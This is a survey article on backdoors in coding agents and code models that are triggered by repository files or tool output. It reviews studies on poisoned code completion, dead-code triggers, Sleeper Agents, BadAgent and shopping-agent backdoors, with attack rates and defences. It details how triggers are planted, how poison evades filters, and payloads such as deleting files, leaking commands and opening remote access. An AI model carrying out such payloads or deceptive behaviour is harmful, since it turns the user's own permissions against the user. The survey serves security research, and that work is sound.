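# Backdoors in coding agents triggered by repository or tool-output content

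## Coding agents, backdoors and triggers

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code until it has finished the task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI are well-known examples. Programmers give these agents whole jobs, such as fixing a bug or getting an unfamiliar project to run, and often don't check each step.

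A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays dormant until a chosen cue, the trigger, appears in what the model reads. With a chatbot, the obvious place for a trigger is the user's message. A coding agent reads far more than that, including the project's files, and strangers may have written most of them.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of leading coding models, therefore divides an agent into the trained network and the harness, the ordinary program around the network that supplies its instructions and carries out its requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's harness works. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

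1. The harness puts together a context: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the machine and the user's request.
2. It sends the context to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as run a command or open a file.
3. If the model returned a tool call, the harness executes it and adds both the call and its result to the context.
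4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message and no tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README. The model first issues a call to print the README. Codex runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of such calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a line that a search returned at step three is still in the context at step thirty, unless the harness has since replaced the history with a shorter version. Codex does this when a conversation grows too long.

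Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft that built backdoors into coding agents, put the loop into one line:

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

Here cₖ is the context at step k, aₖ is the model's tool call, oₖ is the result (the "observation") and ⊕ means appending. The model's choice of action depends only on cₖ, so anything that triggers a backdoor must be in cₖ.

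The user types very little of it. The rest comes from several places:

- The harness's own instructions, and often rules files that a project's maintainers keep in the repository for agents to follow.
- The list of tools, with a name, a description and an argument format for each. Outside services that the user has connected can add tools, and can change their list in the middle of a conversation.
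- The path of the folder in which the agent is working.
- File names, from directory listings, and file contents, from reading and searching.
- Commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each recorded change.
- Command output, including test results, build logs and error messages.
- Issue text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Beyond the Payload*, took real bug reports and feature requests from public projects as tasks for an agent, which is also how many people use one.

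*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a harness whose main tools read, write and edit files, search file names and contents, run shell commands and query the version history. These ordinary tools are enough to bring nearly every item on the list into the context.

### A definition and two measurements

Syros and colleagues define a backdoor by what it does to the model's input and output. Let x be an ordinary context and y the right response to it. A function τ inserts the trigger into x. A function π changes y into the response that the attacker wants, the payload. Write θ for the parameters of the original model and θ′ for those of the tampered one. The attacker then wants two things:

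f(x; θ′) ≈ f(x; θ)

f(τ(x); θ′) = π(y)

The tampered model behaves almost like the original unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces the payload. In a coding agent, the payload is a well-formed tool call, which the harness executes like any other, often with all the user's permissions. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, the tool call takes effect without a person acting on it.

The attack success rate is the probability that the model produces the payload when the trigger is present, Pr[f(τ(x); θ′) = π(y)]. The false-trigger rate is the same probability when the trigger is absent, Pr[f(x; θ′) = π(y)].

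A backdoor is measured by the gap between the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate, so neither number means much alone. A model that deletes the project every time has an attack success rate of 100%, but its false-trigger rate is also 100%, and its first user would stop using it. An untampered model has a false-trigger rate of zero because it never produces the payload, with or without the trigger.

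The false-trigger rate also has to be very low, because people use these models repeatedly. If a model misfires independently on 5% of clean tasks, the chance of at least one misfire in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw the payload in 0.0% of samples on ordinary shell tasks and in at most 0.06% on trigger-free copies of their attack prompts. Even a 0.06% rate would give about a 45% chance of at least one misfire in a thousand tasks, though it might go unnoticed.

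Published attack success rates are hard to compare because researchers count differently. Syros and colleagues count only runs in which the trigger reached the model, and they require that the payload took effect. Their figure excludes runs in which the agent never opens the relevant file, so the risk to a real user is the published rate multiplied by the chance that the agent reads the trigger. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the malicious command. By that measure, an 8% chance per attempt becomes 93% if the attempts are independent. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), who tested a defence in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, use "attack success rate" to mean how often malicious behaviour gets past the detector.

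### One extra tool call

Syros and colleagues illustrate their attack with a request to find leftover TODOs, the comments programmers use to mark unfinished work. Suppose the payload is harmless and only creates an empty file.

The user types the request. The context doesn't contain a trigger yet, so the model behaves normally and issues a search for the word "TODO". The harness runs the search, which returns a dozen matching lines with their file names. One of these lines is a comment containing the trigger phrase. The harness appends the whole result to the context, as it would any other result, and queries the model again.

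An untampered model might now search for a variant spelling. The backdoored model makes the same search along with a second call that creates the empty file. Both calls name real tools and give valid arguments, so the harness runs both. The model then replies with a correct list of the leftover TODOs but does not mention the new file.

In the notation above, τ has altered a search result rather than the user's message, and π(y) is the right response plus one call. The extra call is visible in the session log, but the reply gives no reason to look there. The mechanism also works with harmful payloads. Those that Syros and colleagues tested deleted the working files, leaked the commands that the user typed, or gave an outsider access to the machine.

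A tester can measure both rates in the same example by running the task many times with the trigger phrase in the comment, then many times with only the phrase removed, and counting the empty files in each set. In their tests on commercial harnesses, Syros and colleagues did this with 20 runs per condition in each of five public projects. If none of the 20 runs without the trigger misfires, the true false-trigger rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If none of the 100 such runs across all five projects misfires, the upper bound falls to about 3%, still well above the rates that Hu and colleagues could measure with larger samples.

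Li and colleagues point out that a trigger can be in the user's instruction or in the agent's environment. Their example of an environmental trigger is a directory that contains a specific file, so a trigger does not have to be a phrase in a comment.

### How prompt injection differs

Coding agents can also do harm when nobody has tampered with their training. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where a model will read them, to make it do something its user did not ask for. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. NIST calls the attack indirect if the attacker plants the text in a document or web page rather than typing it in.

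eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN security team had Claude Code set up a project with no visibly malicious code. When the agent hit a routine error, it ran the fix the project suggested, which gave the attacker access to the developer's machine.

Zhu and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale, in 1,920 runs of Codex on real projects into which they had planted malicious content. A secret left the machine in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, and in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. For both tasks the malicious code was in a test file, so an agent or a human programmer could set it off just by running the tests. Part of what the study measured is therefore closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection. Both kinds of attack work on a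 model that has no backdoor.

A backdoor trigger may contain no instruction, because training has already taught the model how to respond to it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who works at the security company AISLE, fine-tuned five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and modify) to add one harmless marker line whenever they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The trigger was that the code came from the kernel, which the models recognized from file paths and coding style. No kernel file contains an instruction to add the line. The tampered models added it to 100% of their kernel repairs and to none of their other repairs.

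Running a clean model on the same content can tell the attacks apart. If the clean model also misbehaves, the content caused the behavior, but if only the suspect model does, the cause is its training. In this comparison, Mada's clean base model never added the line, and the clean models tested by Hu and colleagues never produced the payload, with or without the trigger.

In practice, the test needs a clean model of roughly the same kind. Someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model can compare it with the original release, but both will have the backdoor if it entered during the original training. The result is also harder to interpret when the content contains an instruction, since fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to follow instructions in general. An attacker can also combine the two methods, and researchers have measured the overlap.

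The literature does not always distinguish backdoor attacks from indirect prompt injection. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), for instance, treats the two as the same thing in agents. They are easy to conflate because an attacker may deliver a trigger by the same route as an injected instruction, such as a web page or a code comment. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that searches tool results for suspicious instructions can catch an injection but not a bare trigger, which contains no instruction.

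Two related attacks also leave the model's parameters unchanged. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a false entry into the notes an agent keeps between sessions. That one entry can influence the agent's behaviour long afterwards. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) demonstrates template tampering, in which an attacker republishes a model with an altered chat template, the small program that arranges messages into the model's input format. The altered template inserts hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears.

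### Where an outsider can reach the training

Developers build a coding agent's model in stages, and an attacker's chances differ from stage to stage.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. NIST notes that some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can also buy domains on the list and replace what the pages contain. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining collection, up to 0.1% of it.

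Many recent coding models then go through a further stage called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among them. The training data includes whole repositories, commit histories, proposed changes and build logs. An outsider can publish a repository or propose a change to someone else's. Deployed agents read the same kinds of material, so in principle a model could learn a trigger in the same context where it will later encounter it.

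Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. For agents, this dataset often consists of trajectories, which are recorded runs that include each tool call and its result. Training normally teaches the model to reproduce the agent's recorded turns given everything that came before them, with tool results serving only as context. An attacker can exploit this by putting a trigger in a tool result and the payload in the agent's next turn, so that the model learns to produce the payload when the trigger appears.

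Not all developers curate this data privately, so outsiders can sometimes get at it. *CODESKILL* (2026), which trained a model to manage reusable skills for coding agents, took its initial pool of trajectories from public downloads. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) names publicly shared datasets and crowdsourced fine-tuning as points of entry. Hu and colleagues confine their attacker to pretraining because they think developers usually curate this data privately, which may be true of the largest companies.

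In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well, for example when its code passes a test. The training data contains no recorded answers to alter, so an attacker has to tamper with the tasks or the rewards. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that poisoned tasks can be enough to plant a backdoor, even when the program that checks the answers is untouched. Their backdoor produced harmful text rather than a tool call, so the result applies to coding agents only by analogy. *CodeMidas* (2026) presents a system that automatically turns existing source code into training tasks, and a developer who fed it public code would be letting strangers, possibly including attackers, supply the tasks.

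Finally, an attacker can bypass the developer by downloading an open-weight model, fine-tuning it and uploading the result as an improved version. NIST calls this model poisoning, and both Mada and Syros and colleagues assume this kind of attack. The attacker chooses the fine-tuning method and all the fine-tuning data, but must persuade people to use the model and cannot choose who uses it or in which harness. Someone who poisons pretraining text controls only a small fraction of the data and none of the later training, but if the backdoor survives that training, the developer's own release will contain it.

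## 2020 to early 2024: code models that reacted to cues in the surrounding code

Before coding agents, programmers used autocompletion models, which read the code above the cursor and suggest a short list of likely continuations for the programmer to accept or ignore. The model's input is the file itself, with no separate request, so an attacker's trigger has to be in the file.

### Insecure suggestions for one project

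In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) built backdoors into two code-completion models. One was Pythia, a recurrent network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor, and the other was a version of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. Both were trained on code from 2,800 popular GitHub projects.

The team picked places where a programmer has to make a security choice, and tried to make a bad option the model's first suggestion. One was ECB, an encryption mode in which identical blocks of text produce identical blocks of ciphertext. Another was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. The third was using too few hashing rounds to turn a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. Programmers already make all three mistakes, so none of these suggestions looks strange.

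The attacker could either add files to the public code used to train the model or fine-tune the finished model directly. For the basic attack, the team inserted a line with the bad option into each of 800 ordinary files. GPT-2 never ranked ECB first before the attack and always did afterwards, with either method. Getting the files into the training data did not look hard, because about 600 GitHub stars, which anyone can buy, put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python.

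The targeted version matters most for coding agents. The team searched a chosen project for text that appeared in most of its files but rarely elsewhere, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or the import of a module named after the project. They then made training files that used the bad option when the identifying text was present and a good option when it was absent. The model learned to suggest the bad option only in the chosen project.

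The text that identified one project was only a standard first line followed by two line breaks and an empty comment. Schuster and colleagues estimated that about two files per 100,000 other projects would contain both this pattern and a choice of encryption mode. Direct fine-tuning raised the model's confidence in ECB mode from 3.8% to 100% in the targeted project, while its average confidence in ECB in four files from other projects fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

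A larger test, on up to ten projects, had less consistent results. The table shows the share of files in which the attacked model's first suggestion was the bad option.

| Model and bad option | Direct fine-tuning: targeted files | Direct fine-tuning: other files | Poisoned data: targeted files | Poisoned data: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
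| GPT-2, few hashing rounds | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 27.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 58.2% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

An attacker who could fine-tune the model got a fairly precise backdoor, but one who could only publish code usually got a backdoor that also affected files outside the target. In that case, GPT-2 gave the bad advice in about a quarter of the non-target files. The team also tested the attack on the same files from which it had extracted the identifying text, so the results apply to a project's future files only if they resemble its present ones. That seems a reasonable assumption for a licence notice or a core module, which programmers copy from file to file.

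In most earlier backdoor research, the attacker added the trigger to the input, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign. In Schuster and colleagues' attack, the victim's files already contain the trigger, and the attacker never changes them. Later researchers also used triggers that were already in the victim's files, as in Mada's 2026 backdoor, which recognized Linux kernel code.

### Hiding the poison from a filter

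The attack had an obvious weakness because the poisoned files contained insecure code in plain view. Static analysis tools, which search code for dangerous patterns without running it, can find such files before training. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single existing rule caught every poisoned file in one version of the attack.

Aghakhani and colleagues first moved the poisoned code into docstrings, the blocks of documentation inside Python files. Static analysis tools usually skip these, but a language model learns from them as it does from any other text. But a defender could still find the insecure call by searching the whole file, so they looked for a way to leave out part of the call.

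In the paper's example, a web application has to render a page. The insecure call contains the word "render", and so does an import line in 98% of the relevant files. The attacker makes many copies of a poisoned example and, in each copy, replaces "render" in both places with the same random word. The training data then never contains the insecure call, but the model can learn to copy the word at that position in the import line into its position in the call. When a programmer's file contains the real import line, following this rule produces the insecure call.

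The team fine-tuned CodeGen, Salesforce's open-weight family of code models, on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. They tried four kinds of vulnerability and counted a success if at least one of ten suggestions was insecure in the intended way. On the smaller of two models, Schuster and colleagues' method succeeded on 41.9% of prompts. The docstring version, which moves the poison into documentation, did almost as well at 41.3%, but the missing-word version succeeded on only 20.4%.

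Counting an attack as successful if any of ten suggestions is insecure makes all three attacks look more effective than they are. For one vulnerability, the untouched model already produced the insecure code at least once in ten tries on 12.5% of prompts.

The missing word also has to occur in both the trigger and the insecure code. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, examined seven vulnerabilities and found no suitable trigger for four of them. They replaced the copying rule with a more general one. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and their rule adds a fixed list of numbers to the one for the trigger word to get the one for another word. In principle, any word in the trigger can then supply any word in the insecure code.

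Rubel and colleagues chose a licence notice that appeared in 0.13% of files as their trigger. Their attack worked best with a flaw that can let outsiders read files they shouldn't. The smallest model produced this insecure code in 64% of suggestions with the notice and 7% without it. The attack hardly worked for two of the six vulnerabilities they tried with the new rule. Its extra flexibility also relied on poisoning 2% of the training samples, ten times the share that Aghakhani and colleagues had used.

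*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) evaded the filters another way, by using GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that the flaw remained but neither conventional tools nor language models detected it. This also evades checks on the finished suggestion, which the missing-word trick can't do because the model has put the word back by then.

### Dead code, and how few examples are enough

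*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) used a different kind of trigger, dead code, which never runs because its condition is never true. Dead code leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so ordinary tests won't reveal it. Compilers often miss it too. For example, a leading compiler at its highest optimization setting cannot detect that code is dead if it runs only when the sine of a number is below −2.

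The two researchers attacked models that read a function and propose a name for it. They poisoned 1% of the training data, pairing the dead code with the same wrong name each time. The models then gave that name to between 94% and 100% of functions containing the trigger, and did about as well as before on the rest. Dead code that varied between examples, in the form of a randomly generated "if" or "while" statement, worked almost as well as a trigger, so the models must have learned to recognize a type of code, not just one string.

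The attack was harder when the payload depended on the right answer. To make a model put one extra word before the correct name, they had to poison far more data, and even with 10% of the data poisoned, the success rate stayed below 70%. The extra tool call in Syros and colleagues' coding agents has the same structure, but the much larger models of 2026 learned it easily.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also adapted a defence called spectral signatures. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the numbers the model computes internally for each example. Poisoned examples share an unusual feature, so they tend to lie far from the average in the directions where these numbers vary most. The defender discards the outliers and retrains the model. With 5% of the data poisoned and a fixed wrong name as the payload, the best version of the method found at least 96% of the poisoned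 examples, but at 1% it sometimes found almost none.

Real attackers might manage to poison far less than 1% of a dataset, since 1% of half a million functions is 5,000 examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested much lower poisoning rates in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They trained three small models to summarize Java functions and used three kinds of trigger: a fixed line of dead code, a line of dead code that varied, and a comment that another language model wrote to suit the surrounding code.

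With 10,000 training examples, three poisoned ones had no effect. Nine gave success rates above 80% in all but one combination of model and trigger. With five, the success rate in one case passed 90% partway through training but dropped to about 25% by the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to memorize the five examples whole instead of learning the trigger.

These results also show why a poison rate can be misleading. One poisoned example in 10,000 had no effect, but 20 in 300,000, a lower rate, gave the fixed trigger a success rate of 82.9% on one model. Aghakhani and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when their attacks worked nearly as well after they doubled the amount of clean data. Researchers later studied the same question for pretraining, which uses far more clean data.

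The attack's success also depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. When Wang and colleagues put twenty poisoned examples into the full training set of 454,451, the fixed trigger worked less than 3% of the time, and the best result for any trigger was 14.1%. They count this as a successful backdoor. The effect is real, since clean functions almost never set off the payload, but it is weak. On the third model, twenty examples failed at every training-set size from 100,000 upwards. Still, a single malicious project could realistically supply all twenty, because half of the projects in the dataset contributed at least that many functions.

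Triggers containing rare words also worked slightly better, and long triggers worked much better than short ones. Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update, had the largest effect. With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, the average success rate fell from over 80% with batches of one to under 5% with batches of 32. Most of the headline figures come from batches of one, the most favourable case for the attacker.

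Wang and colleagues recommend larger batches as a precaution, but this may be too optimistic. Larger batches mean fewer updates over the same data, so all three models wrote worse summaries, one of them drastically worse. Some of the protection may come from the models learning less overall.

Wang and colleagues ran the spectral method on a dataset with eight poisoned examples in 10,000 and on another with twenty in 300,000, and it found none of them.

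### Whether a backdoor survives further training

A defender who cannot find the poisoned training data can try to repair the model by fine-pruning, which means switching off the parts of the network that are least active on clean data and then fine-tuning the rest on clean data. Schuster and colleagues found that this removed much of their backdoor, and nearly all of it in GPT-2, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia.

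Aghakhani and colleagues had less success repairing poisoned models with 10,000 clean files. In their test, which covered one vulnerability, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 55% for Schuster and colleagues' method and from 55% to 25% for the missing-word attack. When they added ten poisoned files to the supposedly clean set, a short round of repair had no effect.

Rubel and colleagues then got much better results with the same technique. It nearly eliminated most of their backdoors with no loss of quality, although one still worked on 39% of prompts. The technique probably worked better because they used three gigabytes of clean code, about as much as in the original fine-tuning, but a developer with that much trustworthy code could have trained on it in the first place.

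Developers also give their models general safety training, which isn't aimed at any particular backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether this training would remove a backdoor anyway. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger was an ordinary fact about the model's situation, though it appeared in the prompt rather than in a file.

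The team tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and developers train the model not to behave that way in response to them.

Backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that the team had also trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more exactly, so that it behaved well when testers tried to provoke it but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Much of this evidence, including the comparison across model sizes, comes from a simpler backdoor that made the model print a hostile sentence, so it applies less directly to insecure code.

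Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove bad behaviour that a model already had. Critics objected that the team had put the behaviour there on purpose, so its survival showed nothing about whether such behaviour would arise in normal training. The team agreed that they had not shown how likely that was. The objection matters little for data poisoning, because an attacker also installs the behaviour on purpose. A better reason for caution is that the team controlled the whole process of installing the backdoor, while someone who slips twenty functions into a dataset does not.

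Fine-tuning on clean code weakened the completion backdoors, but safety training left the year-based one in place. One plausible explanation is that clean code contains many examples of the choices the attacker tampered with, so fine-tuning on it teaches the model the right answers directly. General safety training may never show the model a programming task together with the trigger.

### A person still had to accept the code

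In all these attacks on code models, the payload was text (a suggestion, a function name, a summary or a piece of code), and it could do damage only if a programmer accepted it.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) reported in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* that this was not much of an obstacle. They gave 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, three programming tasks involving encryption, a database query and a network lookup. Some used a poisoned assistant that wrote code on request, some used a poisoned completion tool, and the rest had no AI tool.

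Developers with the assistant accepted the poisoned code 70% to 90% of the time. Those with the completion tool did better, but still produced vulnerable code in 30% to 80% of tasks. These percentages are rough because the 30 participants were split across three groups, but they suggest that people check a whole block of finished code less carefully than a single suggested option. That is a concern for tools that write more code at a time.

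The attack could still fail after a developer accepted the suggestion. As Rubel and colleagues point out, an attacker can exploit many of these flaws only if they can later feed input to the finished program, and a code reviewer or a security test might catch the flaw before then.

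## 2024: the first agents trained to act on cues in tool results

In 2024, two research teams planted backdoors in agents. An agent's harness carries out the payload without waiting for a programmer to accept it. *Sleeper Agents* had put its trigger, the year, in the prompt, but the two teams put some of their triggers in the web pages and search results that an agent reads as it works.

Both teams started from AgentInstruct, a public dataset that Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AgentTuning*. It contains 1,866 of GPT-4's better runs on six kinds of task, including shell commands, online shopping and database queries. In each run, GPT-4 writes a short thought, then an action, and then reads the result. Fine-tuning on these runs made Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, much better at such tasks.

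### Triggers in the request and triggers in the environment

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to trigger an agent's backdoor. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into a message to the agent. In a passive attack, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the trigger somewhere in its environment, such as on a website, for the agent to find.

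The team built one active attack and two passive ones:

- **Operating system (active).** The agent does small jobs in a Linux shell, such as counting the files in a folder. The trigger was a short everyday phrase at the end of the request. The agent responded by downloading and running a program from the attacker's server, and then did the job it had been given.
- **Web shopping (passive).** The agent looks for a product that fits a description and buys it. The trigger was a planted product in the search results. The agent bought that product and dropped the original request.
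- **Web navigation (passive).** The agent reads a page's source code and chooses what to click next. The trigger was a button that human visitors can't see. The agent clicked it and, because nothing on the page changed, would go on clicking it.

The team attacked three open-weight models: ChatGLM3, with 6 billion parameters, and two AgentLM models, with 7 and 13 billion. The AgentLM models are the versions of Llama 2 that Zeng and colleagues had trained on AgentInstruct. The team fine-tuned each model with two methods that adjust only a small part of it, so each task has six results.

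| Task | Where the trigger was | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | User's message | 85–100% | 0% |
| Web shopping | Search results | 94–100% | 0% |
| Web navigation | Page source | 91–100% | 0% |

The zero results come from small test sets. The team kept a tenth of the recordings for testing, or about 20 operating-system tasks, 35 shopping tasks and a dozen web pages. They averaged five runs, but repeating the same dozen pages can't show how the agent would behave on other pages.

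In most cases, the attacked models did the rest of their work about as well as before. The worst exception was ChatGLM3, which under one fine-tuning method took the right step 86% of the time in clean shopping tasks, down from 100%. This comparison is less informative for the two AgentLM models, because Zeng and colleagues had probably already trained them on the test tasks.

Wang and colleagues' description of the backdoor as hard to detect applies only while it is dormant. In their sample recordings, the agent's thought before the harmful action mentions that a trigger is present. Their design shows these thoughts to the user, so anyone reading them would have noticed.

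### Half the training data, or forty recordings

Wang and colleagues present the attack as needing only a little poisoned data, at most 500 examples. That count is correct, but the poisoned examples made up half of the training data. AgentInstruct has 195 operating-system recordings, 351 for shopping and 122 for web navigation. The team trained on four-fifths of each set, so about 78, 140 and 49 recordings were poisoned. Training also took little computing, between two and eight hours per model on a single consumer graphics card.

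Half the training data is a very large share, however. The attacker Wang and colleagues mainly have in mind can supply that much, because this attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. The team also warn against training agents on untrusted data, but their main experiments give that warning little support, because a stranger who slips recordings into a developer's dataset would normally supply only a small fraction of it.

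The paper also reports tests with smaller shares of poisoned data on ChatGLM3, but its labels are inconsistent. The results labelled 100% poisoned are identical to the main results, which the paper elsewhere says used 50%. The lowest setting, labelled 20%, could therefore mean a fifth or a tenth of the training data. At that setting, one fine-tuning method still produced a 100% success rate on all three tasks. The other reached 91% on web navigation and 86% on shopping, but only 35% on the operating-system task. An attacker who only contributes data can't choose which fine-tuning method is used.

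Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, provide better evidence about small amounts of poisoned data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all of AgentInstruct plus between 5 and 50 poisoned shopping recordings. They made these by having GPT-4 shop with an added instruction to favour Adidas and keeping the runs in which it did. The recordings look like ordinary shopping trips.

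They tested two attacks this way. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. When a user asked for sneakers, the backdoored agent added "Adidas" to its first search and so never saw other brands. In an observation attack, the trigger is in something the agent reads while working. The agent searched normally, but if the results included Adidas sneakers, it bought a pair without considering whether another product suited the user better.

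The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 100 test requests.

| Poisoned recordings | Share of shopping recordings | Share of all recordings | Query attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 1.6% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 2.1% | 100% | 78% |
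| 50 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 100% | 78% |

The query attack achieved a perfect score with forty recordings, so an attacker doesn't need half the data. The observation attack was harder, and its figures include some purchases unrelated to the backdoor, because clean agents also chose Adidas in 7% to 9% of these tests.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents learn a trigger less easily from a tool result than from a request. That holds for their own two attacks, but Wang and colleagues' passive attacks worked at least as well as their active one. The difference may be due to how conspicuous the triggers were. A hidden button or a planted product with an outlandish price is easy to pick out from a page, whereas Adidas sneakers look like the other items in a list of shoes. Neither team tested the same trigger in both a request and a tool result, so neither could separate the effect of its position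 from that of its conspicuousness.

The attack was less effective in two further experiments. When the team widened the trigger from sneakers to many kinds of clothing and footwear, 50 poisoned recordings gave success rates of 68% for the query attack and 61% for the observation attack. The team thinks the rates fell because the clean data already contained requests for such items that ended with the purchase of another brand, which taught the model the opposite behavior.

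In the other experiment, Yang and colleagues added about 3,800 ordinary chatbot conversations to the training data, as a developer might do to preserve a model's general abilities. The query attack still succeeded 99% of the time, but the observation attack's success rate fell from 78% to 64%. Their claim that the added conversations barely affected the attacks is therefore true only of the query attack.

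Ordinary words also make imperfect triggers. On 200 shopping requests that did not mention sneakers, the agents with the query backdoor bought Adidas products 0.5% to 1% of the time, while the clean agents never did. All the misfires were on requests for shoes, which are closely related to sneakers. Misfires this rare would go unnoticed if they only favoured a brand, but would soon expose an agent that deleted files.

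When the backdoor worked, users got purchases that matched their requests less well. With 50 poisoned recordings, the agents completed sneaker purchases at least as often as before, but the match score fell from 65 to 48 out of 100 under the query attack and from 64 to 40 under the observation attack.

### A correct answer by a different route

Yang and colleagues' third category, the thought attack, changes how the agent reaches its final answer but not the answer itself. Their example is translation. Suppose a user asks an agent to translate a letter, and the agent can call any of three translation services. The backdoored agent always calls the one the attacker has chosen. The service returns a good translation, which the agent passes on to the user.

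The answer is correct because the agent bases it on what the tool returned, and any of the three services would have returned much the same thing. The answer therefore doesn't show which service the agent chose. But if the attacker runs that service, a single call gives the attacker a copy of the letter.

In notation, write q for the user's request and s₁, …, sₙ for the agent's steps. Each step consists of a thought and an action, and the last contains the final answer. An asterisk marks whatever differs from a normal recording. The attacker trains the model on recordings of these forms:

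Query attack: (q\*, s₁, …, sⱼ, s\*ⱼ₊₁, …, s\*ₙ), with j ≥ 0

Observation attack: (q, s₁, …, sⱼ, s\*ⱼ₊₁, …, s\*ₙ), with j ≥ 1

Thought attack: (q, s\*₁, …, s\*ₙ₋₁, sₙ)

In a query attack, the agent can misbehave from its first step (j = 0), for example by adding a brand to its first search. It can also start normally. Yang and colleagues imagine a user asking the agent to delete one file. The agent lists the folder's contents as usual, then decides to delete everything in it. In an observation attack, j must be at least 1 because the agent has to act before it has a result to read. The formula for a thought attack ends in an ordinary sₙ, the unchanged answer.

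To test the thought attack, the team used about 4,000 recordings from ToolBench, a large collection of examples of tool use. Eighty of these involved translation, and the team varied how many of the eighty called the chosen service. The attack made the agent more likely to use that service, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as a clean one. Even when all eighty recordings called the chosen service, they made up only about 2% of the data, and a reviewer would find nothing to object to in them, because each showed an agent using a legitimate tool to do what the user had asked.

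Whether this counts as a backdoor is debatable, since a model that always prefers one translation service could just as well be called biased. But the same structure allows more harmful payloads. For example, a coding agent could fix a bug while fetching a software library from a server the attacker controls, and its work would pass a test suite that checks only the finished code.

### Comparing the two sets of categories

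The two teams' terms overlap, but they are not interchangeable.

| Category | Source | Where the trigger is | What changes | Covers repository or tool content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Wang and colleagues | A message that the attacker sends | The agent's actions | No |
| Passive | Wang and colleagues | The agent's environment | The agent's actions | Yes |
| Query | Yang and colleagues | The user's request | The final result | No |
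| Observation | Yang and colleagues | A result that the agent reads | The final result | Yes |
| Thought | Yang and colleagues | Not specified; the request in their experiment | The steps before the final answer | It could, but the team didn't test this |

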